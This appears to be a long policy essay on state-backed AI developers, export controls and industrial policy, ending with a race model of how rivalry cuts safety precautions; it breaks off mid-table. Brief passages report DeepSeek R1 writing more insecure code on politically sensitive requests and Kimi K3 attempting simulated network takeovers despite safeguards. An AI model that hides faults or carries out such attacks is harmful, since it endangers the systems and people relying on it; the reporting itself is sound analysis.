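TII was probably short of experienced people rather than money or chips. The Emirates had plenty of money. A chip shortage is more plausible, because the American licence requirement came into force about two months after TII released Falcon 180B, but TII had trained that model on rented American machines, and the rules didn't stop it from renting more. Several of the researchers who prepared Falcon's training data worked for LightOn, a French company, and in 2023 some of the model's developers left to found a start-up, Adaptive ML, in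 Paris. A state can hire such a team for one project, but it can't easily keep them when American and European investors will fund them to work elsewhere. MBZUAI may eventually solve this problem by training replacements.

Falcon also lacked paying customers, because TII gave its models away. TII therefore had no such users to report problems with the models or object when it stopped making large ones.

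Mistral had customers and strong researchers, and it could buy Nvidia's chips without special permission. It trails the American developers because it had less money, but it is less clear why it trails the Chinese ones. Moonshot's annualized sales in mid-2026 were less than a third of what Mistral expected for the year, yet Moonshot's best model scores 20 points higher than Mistral's. The number of chips cannot fully explain the gap either, because DeepSeek trained V3 on fewer and weaker ones. Mistral can also read the Chinese developers' papers, and its previous flagship, Large 3, had much the same design as V3.

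Time probably explains some of the difference. Mistral's large chip orders date only from 2026, and the €3 billion arrived a month before Large 4 came out, too late to have paid for much of its training. If so, Mistral's next model should close some of the gap, since 13,800 chips is 3.6 times what Large 4 used. Mistral may also be trying to do too much. It sells models, software, consulting and now computing capacity, and FrenchWeb warns that owning infrastructure brings new costs, competitors and dependencies.

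### Control instead of the top score

Mistral and Cohere would answer that their customers aren't looking for the highest-scoring model. Mistral argues that companies and governments used to ask who had the most powerful model, but now want to use AI without giving up control of their data and systems. Its finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, says customers have become more careful about whom they trust with confidential information. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, wants AI "powerful enough to compete, but secure and governable enough to trust."

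The June 2026 cut-off made this argument much stronger. The French president warned afterwards that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. A company that has downloaded Large 4 can keep using it whatever the US or French government decides. *Mistral Large 4* (Merien, 2026) says the company can also adapt the model to its own work, but needs a commercial licence to sell access to others.

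Mistral's sales give this view some support. It has more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus and HSBC, and private companies are under less pressure than ministries to buy from European suppliers. But some customers are also investors. ASML, for example, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and uses its models, so its purchases are weaker evidence of the product's quality than those of a customer with no shares.

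Customers can also run Chinese open-weight models on their own machines, and those models score better than Mistral's and often cost less. Mistral therefore depends on buyers who distrust Chinese software or want a European supplier to help them install the models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says that customers also want a guarantee of better models in a year, and that Mistral can offer that only by continuing to train its own.

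That guarantee requires Mistral to keep up with the frontier to some extent. A model well behind it may be adequate for searching a company's contracts, where privacy could easily matter more than another ten points on the index. A customer defending a network has less freedom to accept a weaker model, because the attackers may be using a better one.

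## The American government and the leading AI developers

Mistral and the Korean teams are trying to catch up with five American developers that reached the frontier almost entirely on private money. US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford University figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The table shows where each developer's money came from and gives one example of the public help it received.

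| Developer | Main source of money | Example of public help |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, SoftBank and other investors | Defence contract worth up to $200 million |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google and venture funds | Defence contract worth up to $200 million |
| Google | Advertising | Federal research grant behind the original search engine |
| Meta | Advertising | Louisiana sales-tax exemption for data centres |
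| xAI | Elon Musk, outside investors and, since February 2026, SpaceX | Electricity from a federally owned utility |

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations. By 2019 it had concluded that donations would never pay for enough computing power, so it set up a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. Google and Meta could pay for their models out of profits. Google's parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. At that rate, it earns in under two weeks as much as the South Korean state's total planned investment in its frontier programme.

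xAI is a partial exception because of its owner. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, was nearly out of money in December 2008 when NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station. Public purchases rescued the company that now pays for xAI's models, although they had nothing to do with AI.

### What the state contributed

Public research money came first. The National Science Foundation helped fund the Stanford project that became Google, and American military agencies paid for AI research for decades before it had commercial uses. But Canada deserves much of the credit for the neural networks behind today's models. Geoffrey Hinton, who did some of the most important early work, moved there in 1987, partly because he didn't want military funding. Researchers published most of this work, so Chinese and French developers could use it too. Public research money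 therefore helps explain why these models exist, but much less why American firms lead.

Federal contracts have been small compared with private investment. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full $800 million would be about 0.3% of one year's private investment in American AI. A month later OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 per agency, and Google then offered its own for 47 cents, so the developers were subsidising the government.

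Anthropic could also afford to lose the government's business, whereas ICL could never have refused its largest customer. In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Three months later the company raised $65 billion.

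The government mattered far more as a customer for the first integrated circuits than for large language models. Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented the circuits largely with their own money, but for several years hardly anyone except missile and space programmes would pay for them. According to figures the economist John Tilton published in 1971, a chip cost $50 on average in 1962, when defence buyers took the entire output. By 1968 it cost $2.33, and the defence share had fallen to 37%. These buyers needed small, light, reliable parts, and they paid enough for manufacturers to learn how to make them. The government didn't play that part for large language models, because programmers and office workers were paying for them before most agencies bought any.

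Power, permits and tax exemptions are probably worth more to the developers than government contracts. A July 2025 executive order directed agencies to speed up environmental reviews of large data centres and open federal land to them. More than thirty states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Where the tax is 6%, a developer installing $10 billion of chips saves $600 million, three times the ceiling of its defence contract. Texas officials estimated in 2025 that their exemption was costing the state about $1 billion a year. Any large company can claim these exemptions, so they help the whole industry without favouring a particular developer.

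Permission to build data centres may also become harder to get. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey in which American opposition to having them built locally rose by 12 points in four months. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft, Google Among 24 Firms Joining US AI ‘Genesis Mission’* reports that Trump has tried to curb state-level AI rules. The Genesis Mission opens federal data and the national laboratories' computers to AI research, but its purpose is science and energy, so it may do little to help train general-purpose models.

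### Loan guarantees and government shares

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for data centres. She quickly backed away from the idea. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, said there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five leading developers and others would replace any that failed.

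British ministers had no such choice with ICL in 1981. Sacks's reasoning, however, applies only if a single developer fails. The five developers buy many of the same chips and depend on the same investors' enthusiasm, so several could run short of money at once, and letting all of them fail would be much harder than letting one fail.

The government had already bought a stake in Intel, a struggling technology company that lost nearly $19 billion in 2024 and had found few outside customers for its factories. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had awarded but not yet paid out, and it took no seat on the board. In May 2026 the Commerce Department made a similar deal with nine quantum computing companies, which agreed to give it shares in return for $2 billion of grants.

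The talks with AI developers that became public in June 2026 concerned a different arrangement. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, reports that OpenAI would donate shares to the government, which would put them in a fund and might pay households a dividend from the returns. White House officials had reportedly discussed this with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year, but the size of any stake had not been decided. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trump said his economic views and Sanders's were not that far apart.

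A donation would bring OpenAI no money, so it isn't state support the way Intel's deal was. It could still soften the company's budget constraint later. A government whose voters receive a yearly payment from OpenAI's profits would find it harder to let OpenAI fail or to order it to withdraw a product.

### The national champions list

On 15 November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration would name more than two dozen companies as AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The aim was to help them win foreign customers from Chinese rivals, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*. Anthropic was included although the same administration had told agencies in February to drop its products.

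The next day the Commerce Department designated 33 groups of companies under its export programme, which it now calls the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts 19 lead companies, some of which head several groups. This may be the list the Journal had expected. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* describes the champion label in terms of the export programme's benefits, but IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* treats the label as a separate plan.

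A designated group offers foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data tools, models, security and applications. Under the rules, set out in a notice in the Federal Register (2026), it may get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of its export licences and referrals for federal financing. The rules do not guarantee any of these benefits or the approval of a licence. Officials designate every proposal they judge to be in the national interest, without ranking the proposals or limiting their number. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce agency that runs the programme, had received 78 applications by July.

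The American list includes direct competitors, whereas Britain made one firm, ICL, its national champion. The list also came after several of its members had already reached the frontier. In that respect it resembles China's 2017 national team, which also seems to have brought its members more prestige than money. The notice uses the phrase "National Champion Enterprises" for foreign firms. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the models or most of the hardware in a package for its own country, so a package for France could use Mistral's models.

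Nobody knows yet how much financing will follow, or whether the label will change buyers' choices. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the government should use the programme for economic statecraft, and not simply approve deals that companies would make anyway. Microsoft already sells almost everywhere, so its designation could easily change nothing. The notice favours markets where American officials might sway a buyer who is choosing between American and Chinese technology, but it doesn't require applicants to show that officials could do so. Commerce planned to open a second route on 30 November for groups formed around a particular foreign deal, which should make the programme's effect easier to judge.

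### The June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos

The Commerce Department issued its order of 12 June 2026 in a letter to one company, Anthropic. Such a letter can require a licence without a public rule specifying which products need one. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, and other companies had warned officials that users could bypass the safeguards on Mythos and Fable. Anthropic defended the safeguards but switched both models off worldwide.

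A second letter, on 26 June, allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos, the more specialised of the two models. About 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access to it. Fable, the version for the general public, remained unavailable.

On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the licence requirement altogether. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on releasing future models, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Anthropic also promised to give the government access to models before their release. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic had added filters for harmful hacking requests, and MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts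 Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that these would also divert some ordinary coding work to an older model for a few weeks. Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, supported safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers."

Other governments had worried about this before, but the order removed several reassurances. Foreign customers' use of an American model over the internet had not generally counted as an export, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite lawyers who consider this the first time export controls had stopped access to a running model. Allies got no exemption at first, and customers usually had no claim for compensation because Anthropic was obeying the law. Companies in 2026 lost a product they had already built into their work, some of them in the middle of a task, whereas the American refusal of 1965 had kept France from buying a computer.

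The legal position remains unsettled. In November the Commerce Department formally removed an export control on the trained parameters of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The government had stopped enforcing the Biden administration rule that created this control before it sent the June letter, so removing the control offers foreign customers little protection against another letter. A separate executive order in June also set up a standing process for officials to review frontier models before release.

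The strength of the case for a domestic model depends on what a government expects next time. The June order covered only two Anthropic models, so foreign customers could switch to models from OpenAI or Google, or to Anthropic's older ones, and most of these were better than anything a third country had built. A domestic model would be much more valuable if Washington cut off foreign access to every American developer at once. Chinese models are an imperfect alternative because Beijing could restrict them too. Chinese state media said in October that the government had cleared DeepSeek and MiniMax to take their models overseas, which implies that it could have refused.

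### Chinese open-weight models in the American market

The White House official's accusations about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, restarted an older dispute over Chinese AI. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology. That March, OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" in a submission to the White House, and asked the government to consider banning Chinese models that threatened privacy or security. OpenAI had a commercial interest in such a ban, though its security argument could still be right.

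People who favour restrictions worry that a Chinese model could contain hidden faults. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. When the request said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet, the rate rose from 19% to 27%. CrowdStrike thought this might be an accidental effect of training, but a bank that used the code would be equally exposed whether the flaws were accidental or deliberate.

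Weak safeguards are another concern. British and American government testers reported on 23 July that Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting cyber attacks. The model took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models, with some of their safeguards turned off for the test, succeeded in six or seven. This is a good reason to worry about Moonshot publishing the model, but stopping American companies from using it would do little to reduce the risk, because criminals can download the same files whatever the law says.

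Supporters of a ban also say that American sales reward Chinese developers for copying, or for accepting subsidies that let them undercut honest competitors. A ban would reduce the reward for copying, but the subsidy claim is weaker, at least for DeepSeek, which had no state shareholders until June 2026.

Opponents of a ban point to the companies that already rely on Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service system relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. After a ban, such a company would probably switch to one of the cheaper American models, but it would be at some disadvantage to competitors abroad, which could keep using the Chinese one.

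Privacy is a stronger argument against DeepSeek's app than against its published model. The app sends what users type to servers in China, whereas a company that downloads the model can run it on its own machines and send nothing there. A ban would also be hard to enforce. The United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and had largely given up by 2000, because software is easy to copy. Large firms would probably obey a ban while individuals found ways round it, as happened with Brazil's ban on foreign computers.

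A general ban would be market protection in the ordinary sense, and the infant-industry argument can't justify it for OpenAI or Anthropic, which are already ahead. American makers of open-weight models have a better claim to protection, since Chinese developers lead that part of the market. But a ban would remove the competitors those makers most need to beat, and it would leave every American user worse off.

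Earlier restrictions were much narrower. During 2025, several federal agencies and states barred DeepSeek from official devices. The export programme's April 2026 rules exclude Chinese open-weight models from designated packages, even if an American company adapts and runs them. A French open-weight model adapted and run the same way would be eligible. These rules cover the government's own security and purchases, and a company such as Airbnb remains free to choose its own model.

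## What the cases share and where they differ

Firms reached the frontier or came within months of it in four of the eight cases: the East Asian chipmakers, Airbus, the Chinese AI developers and the American AI developers. In the table, "foreign customers" means buyers abroad who could have chosen a competitor.

| Case | Form of help | Pace of the frontier | Domestic rivalry | Foreign customers | Key inputs | Closest approach |
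|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French and British mainframes | Grants, loans, mergers, public orders | Fast: new ranges every few years | Little after the mergers | Few | American designs, later Japanese chips | ICL level with IBM in Britain, 1973 |
| Brazilian computers | Closed market | Fast: American prices fell 28% a year | Strong | Hardly any | Few foreign licences, expensive local parts | Three to five years behind, by a disputed estimate |
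| East Asian chips | Research money, public capital, some protection | Fast: memory generations lasted three to five years | Strong in Japan and South Korea | Many | Foreign licences and engineers | At the frontier |
| Airbus | Loans repaid from sales | Slow: a model sells for about 20 years | None in Europe | Most | Freely available, including American engines | Overtook Boeing in 2003 |
| Chinese AI | Closed market, late state investment | Very fast: new models every few months | Strong | Many | Restricted chips, published methods | A few months behind |
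| South Korean AI | Processors and data | Very fast | Strong | Few so far | About 1,000 processors per team | Tenth in the world on one index, August 2026 |
| European and Gulf AI | Investment, public orders, a state laboratory | Very fast | Little | Some, for Mistral | Chips on open sale in Europe, under licence in the Gulf | Falcon 180B, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 2023 |
| American AI | Tax exemptions, limits on rivals' chips | Very fast | Strong | Many | Best access to chips | At the frontier |

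### Five explanations and their exceptions

The size of the public budget explains very little. France spent more than twice as much as Britain on mainframes but got the weaker firm. Japan's government put only about a third of the French sum into the VLSI project, and Japanese firms led the world in memory chips within a few years. The kind of help doesn't explain the outcomes either, since Brazil and China both shut out foreign competitors and got opposite results.

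A slow-moving frontier clearly helped Airbus, but Concorde failed in the same industry, and Japanese and Korean firms caught up in memory chips, where the frontier moved much faster. Whether followers can see where the leaders are heading may matter more than the frontier's speed. Every chipmaker in the late 1970s knew that the 64K chip came next, and Chinese developers can try out American models soon after they appear. Japan's Fifth Generation project had nobody to follow, and it spent ten years on machines that hardly anyone wanted.

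Domestic rivalry is neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching the frontier. Airbus overtook Boeing without a European competitor, while Brazil's many computer makers all fell behind. Rivalry may help governments more than firms, because a government with several candidates can stop supporting one and still have others.

Foreign sales track success most closely. All four successful groups sold a lot abroad, while ICL, CII and the Brazilian firms sold little. Success may have led to exports rather than the reverse, since good products are easier to export, but Samsung and Airbus were both exporting while they were still behind. Both also lost money for years. The rest of Samsung's group covered most of its losses, and taxpayers covered Airbus's. This suggests that foreign customers help a firm only if someone is willing to cover its losses.

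Mistral is the exception, since it sells to large companies in several countries but trails the best Chinese developers by a wide margin. Japan's early chipmakers don't fit perfectly either, because in Baldwin and Krugman's model they sold about 70% of their 16K chips in Japan.

Chipmakers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had access to foreign technology, while those in China often couldn't find willing partners. But CII also started from an American design, and it never caught up. In AI, access to chips is a poor predictor of how close a developer is to the frontier. Chinese developers can't legally buy the best chips and are months behind, while Mistral can buy as many as it can afford and is further behind.

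SK Telecom's experience supports the same conclusion. It trained its A.X K1 model in 2025 on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of projects kept by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A year earlier, DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 weaker chips and come much closer to the frontier at the time. The frontier had advanced by the time SK Telecom trained its model, but know-how probably accounts for part of the difference.

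### Why eight cases can't settle it

All eight cases are well known, and a programme that failed early and quietly would have been less likely to be included. The four AI cases are unfinished. The cases aren't independent, since Fujitsu, one of the successful Japanese chipmakers, supplied the technology that revived ICL's mainframes. The number of successes and failures also depends on how the cases are grouped. If Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Falcon were counted separately, there would be six failures and four successes.

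With so few cases, some factor will probably fit the outcomes by luck. Suppose that five factors have nothing to do with success, and that each is present in four of the eight cases at random. Each has a 1 in 70 chance of matching the four successes exactly, and a 24% chance of matching at least three of them, which would still look convincing in a table. The chance that at least one of the five factors matches three or more successes is about 75%.

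The case for foreign customers therefore rests less on the table than on the details of how they pushed Samsung and TSMC to improve.

### Two studies of Chinese industry

Studies of many firms can reduce the role of luck. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, find that recent research is on the whole more favourable to industrial policy than older work, which was largely correlational. A correlation between subsidies and poor performance can't show whether the subsidies hurt an industry or the government chose one already in trouble.

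Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Industrial Policy and Competition*, followed medium and large Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007. For each firm, they measured how evenly the government spread its support among the other firms in the same industry, leaving out the firm's own share because officials might favour firms that were already doing well. On their scale, 0 means one firm got everything and 1 means support was spread perfectly evenly.

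Moving from 0 to 1 on the measure of how governments spread support was associated with productivity about 4% higher for subsidies, 6 to 9% higher for cheap loans and 9 to 10% higher for tax holidays. Actual differences between governments were much smaller than a move from 0 to 1. For loans, a difference of one standard deviation was associated with a gain of only 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. The estimate for subsidies roughly tripled when Aghion and colleagues gave more weight to support for young firms, but it did not rise when they gave more weight to large firms.

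One explanation is that two strong firms would prefer to make different products so they don't have to compete. If support is open to both in the same industry, they end up competing there, and each has to improve to stay ahead. A tax holiday for a single national champion does not have this effect.

Aghion and colleagues also claim in their abstract that support aimed at already competitive industries raises productivity growth, but their main results give this little support. Aiming subsidies at those industries made no significant difference, and aiming tariffs at them was associated with 2 to 4% lower productivity, though not all of these estimates were significant. Tax holidays, by their own reading, did raise productivity, by up to about 1.5%.

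The second study looks at one industry in more detail. China built less than a tenth of the world's ships around 2000, then made shipbuilding a priority and overtook Japan and South Korea within a few years. In *Industrial Policy Implementation*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) used data on individual shipyards from 1998 to 2014 to work out what this cost. China didn't publish its subsidies, so they inferred the amounts from how the yards' costs changed once the policy began. They then simulated the industry with and without state support.

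China's shipbuilding subsidies from 2006 to 2013 came to an estimated 624 billion yuan ($91 billion), nearly half of the industry's revenue in those years. They raised China's share of the world market by 42%, but 70% of the extra output displaced production at yards in other countries. Over the long run, every 100 yuan of subsidy brought Chinese shipbuilders only 18 yuan of extra profit.

The table compares other policies that Barwick and colleagues simulated. Conditions differ between the groups of simulations, so policies can be compared fairly only within a group.

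| Group | Simulated policy | Extra profit per 100 yuan of subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Type of subsidy | For new yards only | 32 |
| Type of subsidy | For production only | 50 |
| Type of subsidy | For investment only | 74 |
| Choice of firms after 2013 | All yards | 37 |
| Choice of firms after 2013 | The 56 most profitable yards | 71 |
| Duration | Permanent | 47 |
| Duration | Temporary, with a known end date | 55 |
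| Duration | Temporary, for productive yards only | 75 |

The last group supports Mill's view that protection should be temporary. Programmes of three to five years worked best, because shorter ones gave yards too little time to build capacity. However, the simulated yards act on the assumption that support will end on schedule. Real managers who expect another rescue would behave more like the yards with a permanent subsidy.

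Choosing the right firms roughly doubled the return, but Chinese officials weren't especially good at it. They published a list of yards to favour, which leaned towards state-owned ones. Barwick and colleagues could match 56 of the listed yards to their data, and only 31 of those were among the 56 most profitable. AI developers are probably harder to judge, because a shipyard at least has a record of the ships it has delivered and what they cost.

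The two studies differ on newcomers. Aghion and colleagues found that support for young firms did the most for productivity, whereas money for new shipyards gave the worst return of any type of support. This may be partly because Aghion and colleagues didn't deduct the cost of the subsidies and studied only medium and large firms, so they missed many newcomers that stayed small or failed. Both results are compatible with supporting several firms at first and then dropping the weak ones.

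This is close to the usual account of why industrial policy worked better in East Asia than in Latin America. Barwick and colleagues, citing Rodrik, say that East Asian governments withdrew support from firms that performed badly, whereas Latin American ones had no effective way to do so. (South Korea's repeated rescues of Hynix are an exception that turned out well.)

Neither study measures how far firms are from the frontier. A manufacturer can become 10% more productive and still be years behind, and Chinese shipyards mostly built types of ship whose technology was already mature. Spreading support widely also has a bigger downside in AI than in most manufacturing, because processors are hard to share.

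### Sovereign AI in 67 countries

The CNAS index covers AI projects outside the United States and China that have material public investment and an explicit link to national strategy. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), there were 184 such projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Most are data centres and other infrastructure, and about a third involve models.

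About 40% of the model projects train a model from scratch, and CNAS puts all of those far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, against 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3. (The share is uncertain. The index's own page lists 21 from-scratch projects among about 63, which is a third, perhaps because some projects mix the two approaches or don't disclose theirs.)

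None of the index's 21 or more projects reached the frontier, but most were not meant to. The Swiss canton of Ticino, for example, adapted Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's models. Although the index covers more projects than the eight cases here, it is better evidence of how few governments have attempted a frontier model than of how often such attempts fail. "Far behind" is also an imprecise description of South Korea's entries, since Motif's model ranked tenth in the world that August.

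Most of the other model projects adapt a foreign open-weight model, usually an American one, and the supply of these models may shrink. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) notes that Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed on safety grounds and that Alibaba has signalled a similar move for Qwen. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen accounted for about half of the foreign base models that such projects had disclosed using by January 2026.

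### Managing dependence instead

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country except the United States and China is credibly on a path to an independent frontier model. They recommend cheaper kinds of control. For tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, a government can buy machines to run open-weight or licensed models for ministries and critical infrastructure. Adapting a model to a national language costs a few million more. They cite the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, which argues that countries will fall behind mainly by failing to use existing AI.

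Britain's programme roughly fits this description. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

The remaining risk is another cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. They also advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese. Foreign sales give American developers a reason to oppose cut-offs, but the order of June 2026 showed that a government can overrule them. Woodward and Rogoyski's comparison with GPS suggests that negotiation has limits, since Europe built its own navigation satellites despite decades of alliance with Washington.

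### A $500 billion coalition

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, has tried to price the alternative. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026), published days after the June order, describes a jointly owned developer that could reach the frontier. The European Union, Canada and Australia would start it, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. It would run like a private company, absorb teams from firms such as Mistral and Cohere, and deal with each government through a senior official. Leicht's cost estimates total roughly $500 billion over four years.

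| Item | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, in data centres | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to limit political opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power at the start | 25 |
| Electricity and power grids | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents to write code | 3 |

That is about $125 billion a year, or 44% of American private investment in AI in 2025. Leicht considers it affordable but very unlikely, and writes that "in the real world, none of this will happen." He says readers can take the essay either as a plan or as proof that the idea is hopeless. For now he favours access deals and American investment, which is close to Woodward and Rogoyski's position.

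Leicht's estimate for the computing power looks reasonable. Woodward and Rogoyski, relying partly on a consultancy, put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion. At that price, the 5 to 6 gigawatts Leicht wants would cost $200 to $240 billion, and he adds a premium because the coalition has little experience of building such data centres. Some of his smaller estimates are rougher. He allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the $5 to $8 million a year he quotes, they would cost less than $5 billion. Correcting this would change the total by only about 1%.

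It is harder to say whether the project would have enough computing power. Leicht bases the amount on what one large American developer has already scheduled, but expects the Americans to add more. If they ended up with twice as much as the project, the rough formula for the lag would put the project about seven or eight months behind on a flat budget. If they had four times as much, the project would be about 15 months behind.

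Leicht's plan also needs Washington's permission to buy the chips. The licence that the Emirati company G42 received in November 2025 covered about 1% as many chips. He hopes Nvidia would lobby for the sale, and that the coalition could threaten to withhold the chipmaking machines made by the Dutch company ASML. But existing factories could keep making chips for a long time without new machines, whereas the project would stall quickly without chips. Withholding memory chips would hurt sooner, but South Korea makes many of them and Leicht doubts it would join. He calls the whole tactic "a highly risky bet".

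Leicht wants a staff of about 3,000, mostly former employees of frontier developers, who would bring the newest methods with them. Taiwan set a good precedent when it recruited Morris Chang from the American chip industry before he founded TSMC. DeepSeek got within months of the frontier with researchers who had mostly never worked abroad, so Leicht may overstate the need for American experience. But he is aiming for the frontier itself, where secret methods probably matter more.

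He thinks the project could deploy a frontier model within about two years of its launch. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, took about that long. But it had a single owner who could make decisions quickly, and it didn't need a licence to buy chips. Leicht reports that xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, which also shows how hard it is to stay at the frontier.

The coalition could also break up. Unidata, the joint European computer venture, collapsed after France chose an American partner for CII, and Leicht expects Washington to offer members similar deals. He therefore proposes that governments commit most of their money irrevocably. That would discourage members from leaving, but it would also make a failing project hard to stop, as Britain found with Concorde, and so give the managers a soft budget constraint.

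The project's customers would be a weak check on its quality. Leicht expects coalition governments to be the main buyers at first, and says it might take protectionist measures to push private firms towards its models. He accepts that this would be a disaster if the models were poor. By contrast, Airbus, his template for public ownership, had to win orders from American airlines while it was still behind.

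Leicht's case for spending so much depends on his claim that a model behind the frontier is no answer to a cut-off. He argues that if Washington restricts access to the best models, followers can no longer study or copy them, and a lagging model won't protect a country anyway. If Washington doesn't restrict access, he argues, importing is cheaper. June 2026 fell between these two cases, because the cut-off was brief and partial, and a customer with a decent substitute could have kept working through it. Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that much defensive work, such as reading security logs and deciding which software to patch first, doesn't need a frontier model.

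Leicht sees some value in followers and would encourage them through ordinary economic policy, without a grand coalition. Woodward and Rogoyski's cheaper plan depends more on them, because the strongest open-weight models now come from followers such as Moonshot, and someone has to keep funding new ones.

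## How the number of developers changes the incentive to take precautions

A government that funds a new AI developer gives the existing ones another rival. Precautions such as longer testing or more safety research use time and computing power that a developer could use to get ahead, so more rivals may mean fewer precautions. Most mathematical models of the race support this, but several exceptions matter for state-funded developers because most of these developers are well behind the leaders.

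### A race with two teams or five

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

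A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point, while capabilities can differ by up to ten, so recklessness seldom changes the winner. If µ is 0.5, recklessness matters more than skill because capabilities can differ by at most half a point.

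Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the task would be. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But its AI also becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

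(s × e) / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

When µ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%, while five teams choose 0.2 and the chance is 80%. A team with four rivals expects to win only one time in five, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous, but a small cut in safety improves its chances as much as it would against one rival.

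Lower enmity makes disaster much less likely. At e = 0.5, teams in a two-team race take every precaution, and the chance of disaster in a five-team race falls from 80% to 60%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same idea of enmity to study a promise by developers to share any enormous profits, which would reduce the advantage of winning over losing. Google's shares in Anthropic should have a similar effect on those two firms. State backing could raise enmity. If a government sees a foreign victory as a catastrophe and its developers come to agree, the race becomes more dangerous even if the number of teams stays the same.

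### When an extra team lowers the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams with more information. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of s = x / (e × (n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins and takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. The table gives the chance of disaster in each situation, calculated from their formulas with enmity at 0.5.

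| What teams know | µ | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
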